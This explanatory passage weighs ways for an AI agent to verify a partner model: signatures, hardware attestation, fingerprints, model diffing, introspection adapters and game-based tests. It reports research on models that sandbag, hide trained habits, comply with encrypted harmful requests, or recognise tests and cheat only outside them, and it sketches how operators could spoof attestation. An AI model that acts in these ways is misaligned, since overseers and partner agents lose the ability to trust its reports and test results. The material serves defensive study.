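
An agent that relies on a marker needs it to change if and only if the partner's disposition changes. If the marker never changes, falsebeards get through, which means a high d (the share of falsebeards that pass) in the earlier formula for fingerprint tests. If it changes after every harmless update, the agent turns away sound partners, which means a low a (the share of sound models that pass).

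| Marker | If the disposition changes | If the disposition stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage fingerprint | Usually stays | Stays |
| Signature on the weights | Fails if the file changed, but not if only the prompt did | Fails after any change to the file |
| Hardware attestation | The same, for the file that is running | The same |
| Modification-sensitive fingerprint | Usually changes | Usually changes if anyone has altered the model |
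| Comparison with the parent | Shows some kinds of change | May show changes that did not happen |
| Behavioural test | Changes if the test covers the situation | Stays, apart from sampling error |

In yeast, the clumping protein is both the marker and the help. No known marker of an AI model combines the two, and the refusal-vector fingerprint covers only one disposition, refusal.

### Signing the exact weights

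A digital signature lets anyone check that a file is exactly the one a particular developer released. The developer first runs the weights through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 binary digits (bits). Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

The developer then signs the hash with a private key and publishes a matching public key. In a toy version of the RSA system, the private key might be 7 and the public key the pair 3 and 33. If the hash is 5, the developer calculates 5⁷ = 78,125 and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature.

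Someone who downloads the model calculates 14³ = 2,744 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 5. They also hash the file they received, and if the hash is 5 too, the file is the one the developer signed. If somebody has fine-tuned the model, the hash will be different and the check will fail. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, so that outsiders can't work out the private key from the public one.

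A signature detects every edit to the signed file, but the signature check also fails on a copy that someone has only compressed or converted to another format. Compression is usually harmless, though a quantized copy of R1 1776 began refusing questions again. A signature can also miss a real change. The parent's signature stays valid if an operator leaves the parent's weights unedited and adds a new system prompt, a new tool or a low-rank adapter, which often comes in a separate file.

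A signature also doesn't describe what the model will do, since a developer can sign a deceptive model as easily as an honest one. A signature is more informative if it comes from an evaluator who has tested the model and signs a statement containing the results and the hash of the weights. The hash ties the results to one file, which a name like deepseek-chat cannot do.

### Checking which file is running

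Anyone can show a partner a signed file and then run a different one. Hardware attestation addresses this with processors in which the manufacturer has put a private key that ordinary software cannot read.

1. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. That software hashes the weights before it runs them.
2. A partner that wants proof sends the machine a new random number.
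3. The processor signs a report containing the random number and the hashes.
4. The partner checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, confirms that the random number is its own, and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.

The random number stops an operator from reusing an old report. The report also has to identify the encrypted connection between the two agents. Otherwise an operator could get reports from a machine running the approved model while another machine answered the questions. The partner still has to trust the manufacturer and the software that hashes the weights. Someone with physical access to the machine may also be able to extract its key.

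The report, like a signature, changes after harmless compression. It could include a hash of the system prompt, but many operators change the prompt from task to task, and nobody can hash in advance what a tool or a user will send the model.

Cryptography can also be used to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer. Chauvin and colleagues mention zkLLM, which needs several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. A newer method, TOPLOC, needs much less computation, but it too requires the provider's cooperation.

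### Fingerprints that break when a model changes

An agent that can only send questions to its partner has to look for signs of modification in the answers. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, search for inputs that make those signs as clear as possible. A model's last layer multiplies a list of internal numbers by a table of weights. A change in the table has a larger effect when the internal numbers are large, so the researchers adjust each input to make them large. They then record every token that the unaltered model might plausibly produce at certain positions, and treat any other token as evidence of tampering. With five inputs, they detected at least 99.2 per cent of modified models, whether the modification was fine-tuning, compression or a backdoor.

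These inputs must be sensitive to modification without making the original model's answers unpredictable. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, handle this by choosing the input x that maximises

S(x) − λH(x).

H is the entropy of the model's next token, which is low when the model nearly always gives the same token. S measures how steeply the entropy changes as the weights change, and λ sets the balance between H and S. With five inputs, the method detected even minimal adapter training with up to 98.8 per cent accuracy.

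RESF is also designed not to flag a new temperature setting as tampering. Suppose the original model answers "Yes" 60 per cent of the time, "Sure" 30 per cent and "No" 10 per cent. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to 78, 20 and 2 per cent. No temperature can make "Sure" more common than "Yes", so a reversal of their order would indicate modified weights. Allowing for temperature changes may also hide a change in conduct, since Fraser and colleagues found that a higher temperature made their Llama variants fulfil more unsafe requests.

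Both methods need the original weights to find the inputs, and a trusted third party to store them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way for ordinary users to do it. They look for "border inputs", where the model's two favourite tokens are almost exactly tied. If g is the gap between the two tokens' scores and T is the temperature, the model chooses the first of them with probability

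1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)).

When g is 0, the probability is 50 per cent. If a small change to the model raises g to 0.01, the probability rises to 50.2 per cent at a temperature of 1, which a user would hardly notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995 per cent. An input with a clear favourite doesn't reveal the change at that temperature, because the model picks the favourite both before and after. To find border inputs, the researchers send random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep the ones that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial endpoints they tested.

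This sensitivity is also a drawback, because the log-probability method that the same group used to monitor 189 endpoints can detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, which would seldom affect how a model treats its partners. One of the changes it found was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. The researchers recommend the method as a cheap alarm that prompts a fuller investigation.

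Lineage fingerprints have the opposite aim, which is to persist when the model is changed. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, report a fingerprint that survives fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, merging and deliberate attempts to remove it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FPEdit*, implant one by editing the weights, and 94 to 100 per cent of it remains after fine-tuning. Because the owner adds the FPEdit fingerprint to the model, it is no more connected to the model's conduct than a name is.

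Which kind of fingerprint an agent should prefer depends on how much harm a falsebeard can do to it. Suppose half the models with a family name are exact copies of the parent, 40 per cent are harmless variants and 10 per cent are falsebeards. A lineage fingerprint passes all of them. A modification-sensitive fingerprint that misses 1 per cent of altered models reduces the share of falsebeards among those that pass from 10 per cent to 0.2 per cent, but it also rejects 44 per cent of the models that are safe to work with.

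In the main example, with b = 3, c = 1 and s = 0.9, the agent gains an average of 1.43 per encounter if it helps every member of the family, and 0.86 if it helps only those that pass the stricter test. The stricter test is worth using only if a falsebeard can do about 6 or more in extra damage.

### Comparing a variant with its parent

Somebody who has the weights of both models can try to find out what changed. This is called model diffing. One tool for it, the crosscoder, describes the internal values of both models with a shared list of features, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept. If fᵢ is how active feature i is on a given text, then

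parent's values ≈ f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …

variant's values ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each feature has one direction in the parent, pᵢ, and another in the variant, vᵢ. If pᵢ is close to zero and vᵢ is not, fine-tuning seems to have added the feature. A researcher can then read the texts that activate it and guess what it represents. But Julian Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that the usual way of training crosscoders can make a feature look new when the parent already had it. Yoshida and colleagues add that such methods locate a change but don't produce a verbal description of what it means for the model's behavior.

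Introspection adapters are meant to make fine-tuned models describe their own dispositions. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of variants of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter that made any of these variants describe its own habit when attached to it. A second round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

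Researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden habits and were trained not to confess them. An AI investigator could question each model and make ten guesses about what it was hiding. The investigator succeeded 59 per cent of the time with the adapter, compared with 53 per cent with the next-best tool. In at least one of five attempts, the adapter also exposed seven of nine models that had learned to comply with encrypted harmful requests. For a model with 52 habits that all served to please an automated grader, the adapter revealed 16 of the habits but never the goal behind them.

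The adapter also produces false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models without the habits it had been trained to report, it tended to report them anyway. They also tried it on two models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately do badly on tests. With the adapter, 33 per cent of these models' answers reported some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8 per cent of answers from comparable models that don't sandbag. If one model in ten sandbags, a single such answer raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 10 to only about 19 per cent.

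Yoshida and colleagues point out that the habits in these experiments were put there on purpose, whereas most developers want to know about side effects. They used their survey of 213 variants to train a "delta-aware" adapter. For an input x, let Wx be the output of one of the parent's weight tables and Δ the amount that fine-tuning adds to it. An ordinary introspection adapter adds a correction that depends only on x:

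Wx + Δ + BAx

The delta-aware adapter receives the parent's output and the change as separate inputs. Leaving out a normalisation step, its output is

Wx + B[A₁(Wx); A₂Δ],

where the semicolon means that the two results are placed end to end before B combines them. This requires a variant whose fine-tuning is still stored as a separate add-on, so it would not work on a fully fine-tuned model as it stands.

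In the hardest test, neither the variants nor the categories of dangerous request had appeared in the training data. The adapter had to report whether each variant had become safer, riskier or neither.

| Method | Correct for Qwen | Correct for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-aware adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| Always giving the commonest label | 48.4% | 51.0% |
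| Guessing at random | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Asking the variant, with no adapter | 22.3% | 31.8% |

The delta-aware adapter did better than the ordinary one, but for Gemma it hardly beat giving the same answer every time. Its 8-point lead for Qwen amounts to only about four of the 48 test cases (12 Qwen variants, each tested in four categories). On unseen variants but familiar categories, it beat always choosing the most common label by 8 points for Qwen and 7 for Gemma. Scores without an adapter were low partly because an answer counted as wrong unless it contained exactly one of five set phrases.

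Accuracy can be high even when an adapter misses the rarer outcomes, so the researchers also used macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally. The delta-aware adapter scored 43.5 for Qwen, where random guessing scored 32.5, but only 26.3 for Gemma, where random guessing scored 31.3. It probably missed many of the Gemma variants that had become safer or riskier. Yoshida and colleagues do not break its errors down by type, though reporting a falsebeard as unchanged is more dangerous than reporting a sound variant as riskier.

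It can also write longer reports. A judging model gave 5 out of 5 to its report on the Qwen variant whose ransom demands had sometimes become more persuasive. The report described the demands as something the variant had continued to write, so it missed the change an observer would most want to know about.

### Testing the disposition itself

An evaluator can also examine a model's decisions instead of its weights. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, for example, calculates similarity from how often models' answers to a benchmark agree. When five models played the Prisoner's Dilemma with these scores, their average payoff depended heavily on the benchmark, within a possible range of 1 (constant defection) to 2 (constant cooperation).

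| Source of the similarity score | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 |
| Expert-level exam | 1.02 |

The same five models therefore looked like good or bad partners depending on the questions. Agreement on a personality test may be a poor predictor of whether a model returns help. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* concludes that a score justifies cooperation only if it is evidence of how the partner behaves strategically. Agents do not reliably check this, since many respond to a score regardless of its source.

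A test built from games would be more relevant, and it could measure either how often a partner helps or how much more often it helps when the agent does. Suppose an agent and its partner each face the same 100 donation games. The agent helps in 50 of them, and its partner helps in 45 of those and in 10 of the other 50. The partner therefore helps 90 per cent of the time when the agent helps and 20 per cent when it doesn't, which suggests an s of 0.7, enough to justify helping when b = 3 and c = 1. A partner that helped in all 100 games would have a higher cooperation score but an s of 0, because it would help whatever the agent did.

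The cooperation score shows how risky it is to rely on a partner, while s shows whether helping that partner is evidence of receiving help. Some of the 0.7 could come from both models helping when the stakes are favourable, so the games should be as similar as possible.

Some risk remains even if a model never cheats during testing. In the earlier example where a falsebeard could do extra damage of 100, trusting a partner was worthwhile only if it cheated in less than about 1.7 per cent of encounters. An evaluator would need 180 games without any cheating to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low.

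The calculation depends on the partner behaving the same way in tests as elsewhere. Suppose it cheats in 5 per cent of real encounters but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. It then cheats in only 0.5 per cent of test games and has about a 41 per cent chance of getting through 180 of them without being caught. If it could not recognise tests, that chance would be about one in 10,000.

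Models can learn to treat tests differently. The two sandbagging models came from a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained models to hide their abilities, and ten methods failed to identify them reliably. One of the two sandbagging models hid its abilities only on tests of hacking skill. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish tests from real use, though not as well as people could.

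A model that isn't trying to deceive can still behave differently in situations the test didn't cover, such as when it has access to a payment account. The models that complied with encrypted requests behaved normally when requests were in plain text, so an ordinary test would have found nothing wrong.

### Judging one partner

Suppose a purchasing agent built on an open-weight model meets another agent in an online marketplace. The other agent proposes that they share their suppliers' prices and place a joint order. Its answers match the lineage fingerprint of the purchasing agent's parent model. It also presents a company's valid signature on a variant of that model, and a report that the variant cooperated in 190 of 200 test games.

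The purchasing agent can infer from the fingerprint that its partner probably belongs to the family and is not an unrelated model using the name, but not that the partner still behaves like the parent.

A model that checks the signature its partner presents can infer that the variant's file is the one the company released. If the company is known for careful work, that is some evidence of the variant's disposition, but the signature would be equally valid on a variant trained to cheat. The signature also doesn't show that the partner is running this file, because anyone can download a public model and present its signature. The lineage fingerprint doesn't help with this, since every variant in the family would match it. Hardware attestation would help, as would a modification-sensitive fingerprint made for this variant.

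The test score shows that some system cooperated in 95 per cent of 200 games, so its true rate in games of that kind is probably between 91 and 97 per cent. The purchasing agent can apply this figure to its partner if a trustworthy evaluator ran the test, the report contains the hash of the signed file, attestation shows that the partner is running that file, and the prompt and tools are the same as in the test. The agent also has to assume that the variant did not recognise the test and that sharing prices is similar enough to the games.

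If all of this holds, and sharing prices gains the agent 2 when the partner is honest but costs it 20 when the partner cheats, the expected gain is

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 0.9.

Even a well-documented score of 95 per cent only just justifies the deal, because the gain is almost zero at the lower estimate of 91 per cent. Without the links between the score, the file and the running model, the agent has evidence only that its partner belongs to the family. If a fifth of the family would cheat, sharing prices would lose the agent 2.4 on average, so it should refuse or offer something whose loss would do it little harm.
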